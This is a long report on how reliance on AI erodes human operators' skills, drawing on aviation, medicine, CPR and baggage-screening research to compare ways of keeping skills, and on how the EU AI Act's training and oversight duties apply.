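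Instructors may also need protection from losing their skills. Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* reports that airline and flight-school training managers fear relying on AI could cause "cognitive erosion", and want people to keep authority over critical assessments. If software grades trainees for several years, instructors may lose the judgement they need to notice a wrong grade.

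### What airline pilots already have to do

Airlines have managed fading pilot skills for decades. The United States and the EU both require pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which they can do in a simulator. A US pilot who falls short must make three more under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure.

This minimum is very low. The long-haul captains in the German study landed more than three times as often as it requires, yet long-haul pilots still flew less accurately than short-haul ones. The rule also counts only take-offs and landings, although navigation, cross-checking and diagnosis seem to fade most.

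Pilots also take recurrent simulator checks. Traditionally, European airlines check each pilot every six months, while US captains have a yearly check, with simulator training or another check in between. But pilots can prepare for a familiar test. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular, warns that well-known exercises, such as flying an approach by hand on one engine, may not measure a pilot's skill at anything else. It suggests adding surprises, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

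Two newer methods are meant to make training less predictable. Competency-based training divides the job into abilities, such as decision-making and communication, and describes behaviour that an instructor can see and grade. Evidence-based training uses data from accidents and ordinary flights to choose what pilots practise. Since 2020, EU rules have let an airline replace the traditional checks with a three-year evidence-based programme. It grades manual control and the use of automation separately, so skill with the computers can't make up for poor hand flying. The airline can also use the grades as an indicator for its risk register, provided its instructors mark to the same standard.

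### The FAA's advice on flying by hand

Simulator sessions are short and infrequent, so pilots also need practice on ordinary flights. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert, reported an increase in manual handling errors, based on an analysis of flight data. It urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. The law firm Shackelford's *FAA Issues Safety Alert for Operators Order* explains that following such alerts is voluntary.

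Three years later, auditors visited nine airlines, picked at random from 81, to see what had come of it (DOT Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, 2016). Only two of the nine analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged flying by hand in normal conditions. One airline told pilots to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers said they rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm it.

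Simulator training did not clearly make up for this. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to practise flying by hand. Only 5 of 19 training plans mentioned monitoring, which means watching the flight path, the automation and the other pilot. FAA inspectors told the auditors they did not know how to assess monitoring, beyond listening for the phrases pilots are supposed to call out. A pilot who conducts official checks said most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a check, to reduce the chance of an error.

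Nine airlines are too few for precise percentages, but the audit shows how little the FAA knew about the effect of its alert. The auditors asked the FAA to develop measures of monitoring that airlines could use to train and evaluate pilots, and standards for judging whether pilots get enough chance to fly by hand. The FAA declined to base training on such measures and offered guidance on monitoring duties instead. On manual flying, it pointed to a training rule it had issued in 2013. The auditors left both recommendations open because guidance on duties would not give airlines a way to measure how well pilots monitor, and because the FAA had not explained how it knew the rule would provide enough practice at manual flying.

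That rule is still the firmest part of the US response. Since 2019 it has required airlines to train pilots in manoeuvres including flying slowly by hand, recovering from a stall, and flying by hand after losing reliable airspeed readings, the failure Air France 447's crew faced.

The FAA's later advice is more detailed than its 2013 alert. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, after weighing the weather, traffic, time of day, their fatigue and the crew's experience. It advises airlines against blanket rules such as never flying by hand at night. The 2022 circular adds that airlines should analyse their flight data, results from pilot checks and pilots' reports, then formally assess the risks they find. This would show airlines how their pilots fly, which most of the nine airlines did not know.

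Neither document specifies how much practice is enough. The FAA tells airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This is reasonable because researchers have not established how many hours keep a pilot safe, although pilots who fly by hand more often tend to fly more accurately. But an airline can follow the advice while its pilots practise very little. The control centre avoids this problem by using its register to set what controllers must be able to do, then adjusting their practice until they can do it.

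| Measure | Status | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Binding | Whether to list fading skill as a hazard |
| Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Binding | How much of each flight the pilot flies by hand |
| Recurrent simulator training and checks | Binding | How well pilots cope with events they have not rehearsed |
| Manual manoeuvres in US airline training | Binding since 2019 | Whether they provide enough practice |
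| Flying by hand on passenger flights | FAA advice | Whether an airline allows it, and how often |
| EASA's ORG provisions on AI | Guidance, with binding rules still in draft | Pass marks and test intervals |

### When to retrain outside the schedule

Some events, most obviously an update to the AI system, can make an operator's training out of date before the next test. Hayes and Skogstad interviewed ten experts in aviation safety and AI. One described manufacturers that spend five years on a component and then leave it alone, but worried that new versions of AI software would arrive before anyone could assess how the last one had performed in service. Another warned that every round of training or fine-tuning an AI system can create hazards that earlier versions did not have.

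An update also changes what operators need to know about the system's limits. A controller who has learned that the tool does badly near storms may keep rejecting its advice after the developer has fixed the fault, or trust it where the new version performs worse. Before switching, the centre could run both versions on 1,000 recorded conflicts. If the versions give different advice on 40, instructors can build an exercise from those cases, but if they differ on only two, a written notice may be enough.

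Operators need training when their tasks change, even if the software stays the same. If the control centre lets the tool send instructions to pilots by itself, controllers lose practice at another part of the job and have more to monitor. Pilots on long flights also lose practice, because these flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest, and there are very few landings to share among them. The FAA advises airlines to make sure that each of these pilots regularly gets time at the controls. Flying with a single pilot would be a more drastic change. One of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees pointed out that new pilots now learn by working beside a captain, and that if they flew alone they would need a captain's ability on their first day.

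A long period without outages should also prompt training, though it is easy to overlook. The FAA advises airlines to plan how pilots will regain their skills after short and long absences. A controller whose tool has worked perfectly for eight months has been at work, but has had a long absence from the tasks the tool does. The centre should therefore track the time since each person last worked without the tool, and simulate an outage if there hasn't been a real one. Skills decay at such different rates across tasks that an average can't determine how long controllers can safely go without practice, so the centre has to work that out from its own results. If controllers pass after two months without practice and start failing after four, three months is too long to be safe.

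The last trigger is an incident, which may be an accident, a badly handled outage, or a wrong answer that somebody nearly accepted. It may have happened at another organisation, since everyone who deploys the same system is exposed to the same faults. When an incident reveals a gap in skill, operators need to practise the response as well as read a notice about it. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the procedure issued after the Lion Air crash but could not make it work.

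Deployers hear about near misses only if people report them. Under EASA's ORG-05, operators, suppliers and others should have a way to report weaknesses in an AI system. Interviews at Turkish Airlines suggest that staff may hesitate to challenge an AI system when it is unclear who is accountable for the decision (Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok, 2026, *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry*). Staff who hesitate to challenge the system are also unlikely to report that they almost followed its bad advice.

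### Proposals for AI

Several recent papers propose extending these methods to AI. Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry add AI to each standard part of a safety management system, so that policy defines who has authority over a decision, risk assessment covers over-reliance, and training teaches people to question the output. They list skill degradation as a consequence of high automation and propose handling it by managing staff competence. They argue from theory and regulations, and tested none of their proposals.

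Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), in *Training Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation*, focus on competency-based and evidence-based training. They call for "deliberate skill preservation" and simulator scenarios in which the AI system behaves ambiguously and there is no clear right answer. Instructors would grade whether pilots recognise their confusion, say so and act in time. Such scenarios suit AI better than drills on known failures do, but they may be hard to grade fairly because two instructors could disagree about what the pilot should have done.

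At Turkish Airlines, where AI helps with flight planning, crew schedules, maintenance and safety analysis, Sarikaya and colleagues match existing competencies to work with AI:

| Existing competency | What the instructor looks for |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Recognises when the AI system is uncertain or its behaviour has drifted |
| Decision-making | Evaluates its recommendations critically |
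| Communication | Clearly explains any disagreement with it |
| Workload management | Balances monitoring with stepping in |

An airline could adopt this list without designing a new training system. But all four rows describe work done while the AI system is running. A flight planner could earn top marks in each and still be unable to plan a flight when the software is down, so the list needs a fifth row for unaided performance. The evidence comes from interviews and company documents, and two of the three researchers work for the airline. The researchers also note that regulators have no agreed definitions of good behaviour with AI, so each airline has to write its own.

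### Cost and the risk of practising on live operations

Deployers may object that this training costs too much. At the control centre, 60 controllers who each spend half a day in the simulator every three months use 120 working days a year. If each works 200 days, that is 1% of their time, and the centre must also pay for the simulator and the instructors. The daily hour without the tool is a small burden if traffic is light, because the centre does not need the tool's extra capacity then. The burden is much heavier for a small organisation with no simulator and nobody to cover shifts. Skills also vary in value, and a deployer that has calculated that a skill is not worth keeping should save the money.

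A manager also sees the 120 days lost to practice every year but may never see the accident that practice prevents. Writing the thresholds into the register beforehand makes it harder to cancel practice merely because nothing has gone wrong.

A more serious objection to practising on live operations is that an error can hurt people who never agreed to take part in training. The crew of the Airbus that struck its tail at East Midlands were flying by hand in fairly good weather. The FAA responds to this risk by letting the captain decide whether to fly by hand, since the captain can consider the conditions on the day and switch the autopilot back on. That keeps the risk low, but it also means pilots mostly practise when flying is easy.

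Pilots can't practise some skills on passenger flights. Above 29,000 feet, aircraft may fly as little as 1,000 feet above or below one another, and US airlines have to use the autopilot to keep that separation. In its 2013 alert, the FAA therefore suggested practising manual flying outside this airspace. The crew of Air France 447 had to fly by hand at about 35,000 feet. Pilots can learn to handle that situation only in a simulator, and only if it reproduces how the aircraft handles at that height.

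## Which methods of keeping skills work?

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish colonoscopy study, told Lenharo in 2026 that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Researchers have tested several possible remedies, but mostly in work that doesn't involve AI.

Some of these tests measure what people can do unaided after several months, which is the right way to test for de-skilling. Others measure only whether people catch more of a machine's errors, or accept less of its bad advice, during a single session. A method that makes people more alert for an hour may not preserve their skills.

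### Refresher practice

The strongest evidence on keeping skills over months comes from cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and breaths given to someone whose heart has stopped. Most people who learn CPR rarely have to do it, so it is a little like taking over from an AI system that seldom fails. In a refresher session, people practise on a manikin, often while a screen shows whether they are pressing deep and fast enough.

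*Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* (Lee, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found that people generally kept more CPR skill after spaced sessions than after a single course. It gives no average effect because the studies measured too many different things. Only three studies had a low risk of bias. Two of those compared training schedules, and both tested American nursing students. In one, students who trained in spaced sessions were better at compressing the chest to the right depth three months later than students who trained in one block.

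Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues ran the other trial, reported in *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*. For a year, some students refreshed their CPR skills every three months, some every six, and some on personal schedules set by a computer model of their performance. According to Lee, the personal schedules improved retention, which is useful to deployers because people forget at very different rates.

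The best fixed interval between training sessions is less clear. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found that overall CPR scores rose from 86% at the start to 96% with training every three months and 95% with training every six. They conclude that six months may be enough. But scores for compression depth rose from 60% to 83% with three-monthly training and to 75% with six-monthly training. The margins of error overlap, so it is unclear whether the shorter interval helps more with depth. *Preservation of Basic Life Support Competencies Among Certified First Responders* notes that the recommended interval for first responders still rests largely on expert opinion.

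A deployer could find the right interval for its own staff by copying the design of *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019). The study randomly assigned people to practise every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months and compared them after a year. Practice consisted of repeated two-minute attempts with coaching, so the method can be cheap.

These CPR trials don't show how often a doctor should practise diagnosis. CPR is largely physical, and cognitive skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. CPR also follows the same steps each time, whereas every patient a doctor diagnoses is different. Refreshers for diagnosis would need new cases each time, because doctors would remember the answers to old ones. The trials also didn't include people who spent the months between sessions using an AI system that did the task for them.

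### Simulator sessions with the AI off or wrong

A simulator lets operators practise failures that would be too dangerous to create at work. An instructor can switch the AI system off or make it give bad advice. These exercises train different skills, so a controller who copes well with an announced outage may still accept unsafe advice.

Gan and Gan cite work by McGaghie and colleagues in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. This is good evidence that people can learn in a simulator, but it doesn't show how long they keep what they learn or how much practice they need once AI does the task.

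Experience in aviation is less encouraging. Regular simulator sessions did not keep the German long-haul pilots as accurate as their short-haul colleagues, and practice with puzzling instrument readings did not seem to help Casner's pilots. Neither study included pilots who had gone without simulators, so neither result shows that simulators are useless. The pilots may also have practised familiar exercises that did little to prepare them for unfamiliar failures.

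It matters which cases people practise on without the tool. Gan and Gan point out that an automated checker may fail because the work has drifted beyond what it can handle, which leaves people with unfamiliar cases. Air traffic controllers who practise without the tool only on their usual traffic would be training for an easier event than this kind of failure.

The cost of training depends heavily on the job. A control centre needs a full simulator, but a hospital could train doctors in diagnosis using past cases with known outcomes. The doctors would list possible diagnoses without the model and then see the right answer straight away, sooner than they do with real patients.

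### Scheduled work without AI

Operators can also practise on real work by switching the AI system off for an hour a day or one day a fortnight. They then do the whole task, including parts that a simulator may leave out, and the deployer needs no extra equipment.

Pilots who have recently flown by hand tend to be more accurate, which is encouraging but only a correlation. In the colonoscopy studies, the Polish and Japanese doctors all kept doing some of their work without AI, yet their unaided detection fell in Poland and did not fall in Japan. If AI caused the fall in Poland, the unaided work those doctors did was not enough to prevent it.

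One possible reason is that work without AI helps only if people put in the effort. A doctor who is used to marks on the screen may search passively on a day without them, and so practise searching passively. Feedback might prevent this, for example if a colleague reviewed some of the recordings and told her what she had missed.

A fair test would take doctors who all use AI and randomly give half of them regular days without it. After six months or a year, researchers would test how well all the doctors work without AI. The Polish and Japanese studies can't replace such a trial, because neither had a group that used AI all the time.

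Deployers should probably set the schedule, since people are poor judges of their own ability. Tsim and colleagues describe a study by Cleary and colleagues in which 157 first-year medical students examined virtual patients. Depending on the task, 95% to 98% of them overestimated how well they had done. Experienced staff may judge themselves better, but waiting until they feel rusty is still risky.

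The main drawback is that people lose the benefit of the AI system while it is off. Suppose a model helps a doctor catch two more serious illnesses in every 100 patients, and she sees 1,500 patients a year. If she works without it for a tenth of them, she will miss about three illnesses a year that she would have caught with its help. The hospital should do this calculation with real numbers. It can avoid most of the harm by having the model check those cases after she has finished them.

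### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, but they hardly ever see a real bomb. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Operators who check a reliable AI system's output face the same problem, because nearly all of it is correct.

Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored picture of a threat to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added picture. At many European airports, screeners who catch too few fakes must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection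 for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

Laboratory experiments show that inserting extra targets can improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in a tenth of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target, students found 74.4% of the targets in the ordinary displays, up from 68.7%, without raising more false alarms. Simpler remedies have often failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

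However, the benefit was narrow. In another of the experiments, inserting only one of the two letters did not help students find the other. Eye tracking suggested that the inserted targets drew students' eyes towards similar shapes and did not make them search more thoroughly. All these gains also occurred within a single session.

Some evidence comes from real airports. Becker and colleagues cite a study by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not, but airports that choose to adopt it may differ in other ways. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million inserted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners detected a larger share over time, but they may have become familiar with the pictures,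 and the study had no comparison group.

The evidence better supports using the system to measure detection. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners caught 79% of the items. A screener whose score on fake threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item. Screeners did better on the fakes than on the real items, so the scores are more useful for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

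One reason may be that some fakes are easy to recognise. In the 2022 study, 51 screeners judged that 34% of the pictures contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment in which threats were easier to spot when they lined up badly with the other contents of a bag. The effect was small. Without this flaw, screeners at the airport would have missed an estimated 12.8% of the fakes instead of 11.7%.

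Inserting test cases into routine work can also work outside airports. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 test cases, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's routine breast screening over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher share of these cancers in routine work than when they reviewed the same 100 cases in one session. A test in which half the cases are positive can therefore make people look more vigilant than they are at work.

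A hospital could insert lists of diagnoses it knows are wrong, as long as it removed them before anyone treated a patient. It would have to include many kinds of error, since practice at spotting one kind may not help with another. Measuring each doctor's performance would also be slow. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 inserted threats per screener gave a rough measure of performance, and that decisions about individuals required several hundred. A doctor who reads 30 lists a week, 3% of them inserted, would need more than two years to see 100. Pooling results across a department would be faster.

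Inserted errors keep people looking for mistakes but don't give them practice at the task. A doctor could become very good at spotting inserted errors in the model's lists while losing the ability to write a list herself.

### Handing tasks back

An automated system can also occasionally return a task to the operator and then take it back, which researchers call adaptive task allocation. The system can do this on a fixed schedule or only when the operator seems to be paying too little attention.

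*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested both versions in a flight simulation with three half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel while automation controlled the engines, and they had to notice when the automation failed. They noticed few failures in the first 40 minutes. Then one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. Everyone else left the engines to the automation throughout.

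After the engine task went back to the automation, both groups that had used these handovers detected significantly more failures than before. Ten minutes of manual work may have reminded people how the engines should behave, or just broken the monotony. The experiment measured monitoring over only 90 minutes, so it did not test whether handovers help people keep a skill for months.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a similar idea for AI agents, in response to the problem Bainbridge described. A system that assigns work would track the skills of junior staff and give them tasks slightly beyond their current ability. This could give juniors better practice than random tasks would, but nobody appears to have tested over months whether such handovers maintain people's unaided performance.

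Bad timing could also make handovers dangerous. If the tool suddenly hands a controller a conflict between two aircraft during a busy period, the controller may have no clear picture of the surrounding traffic. The tool would have to hand work back when traffic is light and warn the controller first, so the controller would get little practice at sudden handovers.

### Asking for the operator's judgement first

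An interface can require operators to commit to an answer before it shows them the AI system's. Designs that interrupt quick acceptance of an answer are called cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

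In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues published experiments that applied forcing functions to AI advice. These did more to stop people accepting wrong advice than explanations of the advice did. However, people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Staff who dislike a design may type anything to get past it, or persuade their manager to remove it.

More recent summaries of the research are less optimistic. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

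Making answers easier to check may work better than making them harder to accept. *AI Watchdog* also describes five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A model that lists diagnoses could show which test result would rule out each one. This would help the doctor check the list but wouldn't give her practice at writing one.

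Forcing functions could preserve skill in a way that explanations cannot, because they make operators do the task each time. Studies of learners give some reason for hope. The maths tutor that withheld full answers did less harm than the open chatbot, and the puzzle solvers who worked alone for longer improved more. When Wu and colleagues raised the price of help, the average number of requests fell from 6.7 to 3.3, although this difference was only weakly significant. But these studies covered people learning something new, and nobody appears to have tested whether committing to an answer first preserves experienced operators' unaided performance over months.

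Even so, the method has the practical advantage of recording the operator's own answer before they see the AI system's. A hospital could compare these first answers with the final diagnoses and notice a decline within weeks. The scores might be slightly too low, because doctors who know that help is coming may not try their hardest, so the hospital would still need occasional tests with the AI system off.

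If writing a list first adds two minutes per case, a doctor who sees 30 patients a week spends an extra hour a week on it. The hospital could cut that to 12 minutes by requiring the list for only one patient in five, but it does not know whether that would be enough practice.

### Comparing the methods

Refresher practice has the best evidence for preserving a skill over months, so it is a sensible starting point for skills that operators rarely use. Inserting errors is more useful for testing whether operators still notice mistakes. The costs below are rough judgements, since few of these studies measured costs.

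| Method | Skill it serves | Strength of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresher practice | Procedures that people rarely use, and perhaps reasoning if the cases vary | Moderate over months, from randomised trials of CPR; untested for work with AI | Low if sessions are short |
| Simulator sessions with the AI off or wrong | Taking over and detecting failures | Good for learning specific skills; indirect and mixed for keeping them | High with a full simulator, low with past cases |
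| Scheduled work without AI | The whole task | Weak and mixed over months and years, from observational studies | Lost output, and worse results where the AI system helps |
| Inserted threats or errors | Detecting failures | Good as a measure; gains in detection shown mainly within a session | Low per case, but the examples must be realistic and varied |
| Handing tasks back | Monitoring | Positive in a 90-minute experiment; apparently untested over months | Low if the timing is good |
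| Operator's judgement first | Reasoning and checking | Mixed within a session; apparently untested over months | Some time on every case, and users' dislike |

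## Who is legally bound to train operators?

Practice without AI costs money and takes working time, so many deployers will arrange it only if the law requires it. The main EU law on the subject is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which has been taking effect in stages since 2024. Some of its provisions cover every AI system, but the strictest duties concern those classed as "high-risk".

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and border control. The classification depends on the purpose the developer intends. If a company sells the chest-pain model for diagnosis, it is probably a high-risk medical device. If doctors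 type the same symptoms into a general chatbot, the chatbot probably isn't high-risk. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May 2026. They do not explain the duties themselves, and Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on those would follow.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
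|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Developers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support AI literacy among staff | February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 9 | Developers of high-risk systems | Find and reduce risks, and train deployers "where appropriate" | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 13 | Developers of high-risk systems | Supply instructions for use | December 2027 or August 2028 |
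| 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give oversight to competent, trained people | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

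Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a developer has put even one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model, and the high-risk duties apply only once the model's design changes significantly. A private hospital that buys such a system in 2029 could therefore have no duty under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Developers update AI software often, so the exemption may not last long, depending on which updates regulators consider significant.

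### What developers of high-risk systems must do

*Article 9*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires a developer to run a risk management process for the whole life of the system. The developer must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. For the remaining risks, it must take other protective measures where appropriate, and provide information and, where appropriate, "training to deployers". It must also consider how much knowledge, experience and training it can expect the deployer to have.

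The training duty is weakened by the developer's room to judge when training is appropriate, and by the fact that the training goes to the deployer, which is an organisation. A developer that spent a day with a hospital's IT department might claim to have met the duty without training any doctors.

There is a good argument that a developer would have to treat de-skilling as a risk under Article 9. Researchers have warned about it for decades, it comes from using the system as intended, and patients may be hurt if doctors can no longer catch the system's errors. But Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The developer could design the chest-pain model to ask for the doctor's own list first, and it could tell hospitals what is known about skill loss. The most direct remedy is to give doctors a day a fortnight without the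 model, which the developer can't do. It could therefore accept that de-skilling is a risk and still leave that remedy to somebody else.

*Article 13* requires the instructions for use to describe, among other things, the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could make it dangerous, the measures for human oversight, and the maintenance measures it needs, "including their frequency". It does not require them to state what training operators need or how often they should practise. A developer may include this among the oversight measures, and a careful one would, but a hospital could receive instructions that are complete under the article and do not say when its doctors should be retested.

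*Article 14* requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. The people who oversee it must be in a position to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it produces
- stop it safely

The developer can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

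The AI Act's mention of automation bias is unusual because legislators wrote a concept from outside the law into a binding rule. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility between developers and deployers for dealing with the bias as asymmetric. Developers have an explicit duty to enable awareness of it, while the deployers' duty in Article 26 does not mention it.

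### What deployers must do

The most important training duty for a hospital or an employer is in *Article 26*, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

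Under this duty, the people a hospital puts in charge of oversight must actually have the necessary competence, so offering them a course is not enough. But the Act sets no test and no interval for retraining, and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. Like EASA's ORG-03, the monitoring duty covers the AI system but not what operators can do without it.

Other laws still apply alongside Article 26. The EU's 1989 directive on safety at work, for instance, requires employers to train workers when introducing new technology. But the directive is meant to protect the workers' own health and safety, and in the cases that matter most here, the person at risk is a patient or a passenger.

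### Do these duties protect old skills?

No article of the AI Act mentions de-skilling or expressly requires operators to keep a skill they had before they began using the AI system. Whether the Act implies such a duty depends mostly on what "necessary competence" means in Article 26.

On a narrow reading, the necessary competence means knowing about AI. *Recital 91* in the Act's preamble supports this reading, explaining the competence as "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy". The definition of AI literacy covers the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. A doctor could have those skills and that knowledge and still be unable to diagnose chest pain.

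On a broader reading, the overseer must have whatever knowledge she needs to notice unexpected behaviour and override wrong answers. If the model lists possible diagnoses, she needs medical knowledge. The recital's "in particular" allows this reading. Article 26 also requires overseers to "have" the competence, which suggests that the duty lasts as long as they do the job. A hospital would then be in breach if it kept a doctor in charge of checking the model after her diagnostic skill had faded.

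The broader reading is more convincing, because oversight by someone who can't recognise a wrong answer would defeat the purpose of Article 14. No court has had to choose between the two readings, since the duty does not apply yet. The Commission could settle much of the question before a court does, in the guidelines on Article 26 that the Act requires it to issue. Stating there that competence includes the ability to judge the output without the system's help would do more to preserve old skills than anything now in the Act.

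Even then, the protection would cover only the skill needed to check the system, which may be less than the skill needed to do the work without it. Article 14 provides for stopping a system "in a safe state". That may be enough for a recruitment tool, but in an emergency department patients keep arriving, and somebody has to diagnose them without the system.

Article 26 gives beginners even less, because it concerns the people who oversee the system now. A student who will oversee it in ten years has no claim to practise without the system. A hospital that trained nobody would break the rule only when its last competent doctor retired, and it would then have no quick way to comply.

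Many of the AI systems that raise concerns about skill loss are also outside the Act's high-risk category. These normally include a programmer's coding assistant and software that prepares tax reports for an accounting firm like AccComp. For workers who use these systems, the Act's only training duty is in Article 4.

### The softer duty on AI literacy

Article 4 originally required developers and deployers to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who use AI systems on their behalf, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*. Since 27 July 2026 they have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The amended article also states that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They must still take account of what their staff already know, how the system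 will be used, and on whom.

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account of the negotiations by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to drop the duty and have governments encourage literacy instead. The European Parliament insisted on keeping a weaker duty of "support", and the final text closely follows Parliament's wording.

Suppose a hospital sends its doctors a twenty-minute video about its chest-pain model, and a quiz then shows that half of them can't name a case the model handles badly. Under the old wording, a regulator could have asked why the hospital did no more when its doctors clearly knew too little. Now the hospital can answer that it took a measure to support them. The regulator could still object that the video didn't address the doctors' actual work, but could no longer object solely because they had learned too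 little.

The main argument for the change is proportionality. Article 4 covers a bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot as well as a hospital. In the preamble to the 2026 regulation, the European Union argues that a strict duty does not suit every organisation and particularly burdens smaller companies. A "sufficient" level of AI literacy is also hard to define across so many uses. Employers who fear a penalty may buy certificates that prove only that people attended a course. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, similarly argues that no single training standard could fit such varied needs. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), from a German provider of AI courses, welcomes the change as pragmatic because the duty survives.

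The old duty was also less strict than its critics implied. It only required employers to do their best, so they didn't have to guarantee anyone's competence either.

The first argument against softening the duty is that people can be trained without learning. Trainees are poor judges of what they have learned, as the Turkish pupils with the AI tutor showed. Employers who must provide training, but not bring staff to any particular level, have little reason to find out whether it worked. Legislators could also have relieved small firms without relieving large ones, by exempting low-risk uses or companies below a certain size. Instead, they softened the duty as much for a hospital group as for the bakery.

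The timing makes the objection stronger. Article 26 is supposed to provide the stricter rule where the stakes are high, but it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, Article 4 is the Act's only general duty to train the people who use AI. National authorities were due to start enforcing Article 4 in early August 2026 (Linklaters' *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers* gives 2 August), but legislators softened it about a week earlier, so the authorities never enforced the original, stricter version.

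A softer duty would be reasonable for low-risk uses if Article 26 were already in force. Because Article 26 has been delayed, softening the duty now leaves high-risk work with less protection than it would have had under the original Act, for at least sixteen months. Employers still have some reason to train people properly, because harm can lead to a lawsuit. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy may breach the duty of care, especially if someone gets hurt, and recommends keeping training records.

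For old skills, however, the change of wording makes almost no difference, because both versions concern literacy in AI.

### Why most of the Act does not bind aircraft systems

Aviation, the industry with the longest experience of skill loss, is largely outside these rules. The high-risk duties apply directly to medical devices, which fall under Section A of Annex I. Section B lists laws for industries with their own approval systems, including cars, trains, ships and aviation. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Articles 4, 9, 13, 14 and 26 are not among them.

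The aviation entry in Section B refers only to unmanned aircraft and their equipment. AI in a crewed airliner therefore seems to fall outside the high-risk category, so Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26 would not apply to it either. In both cases the exemption covers the product, not the company, so an airline whose office staff use a chatbot has to support their AI literacy like any other employer.

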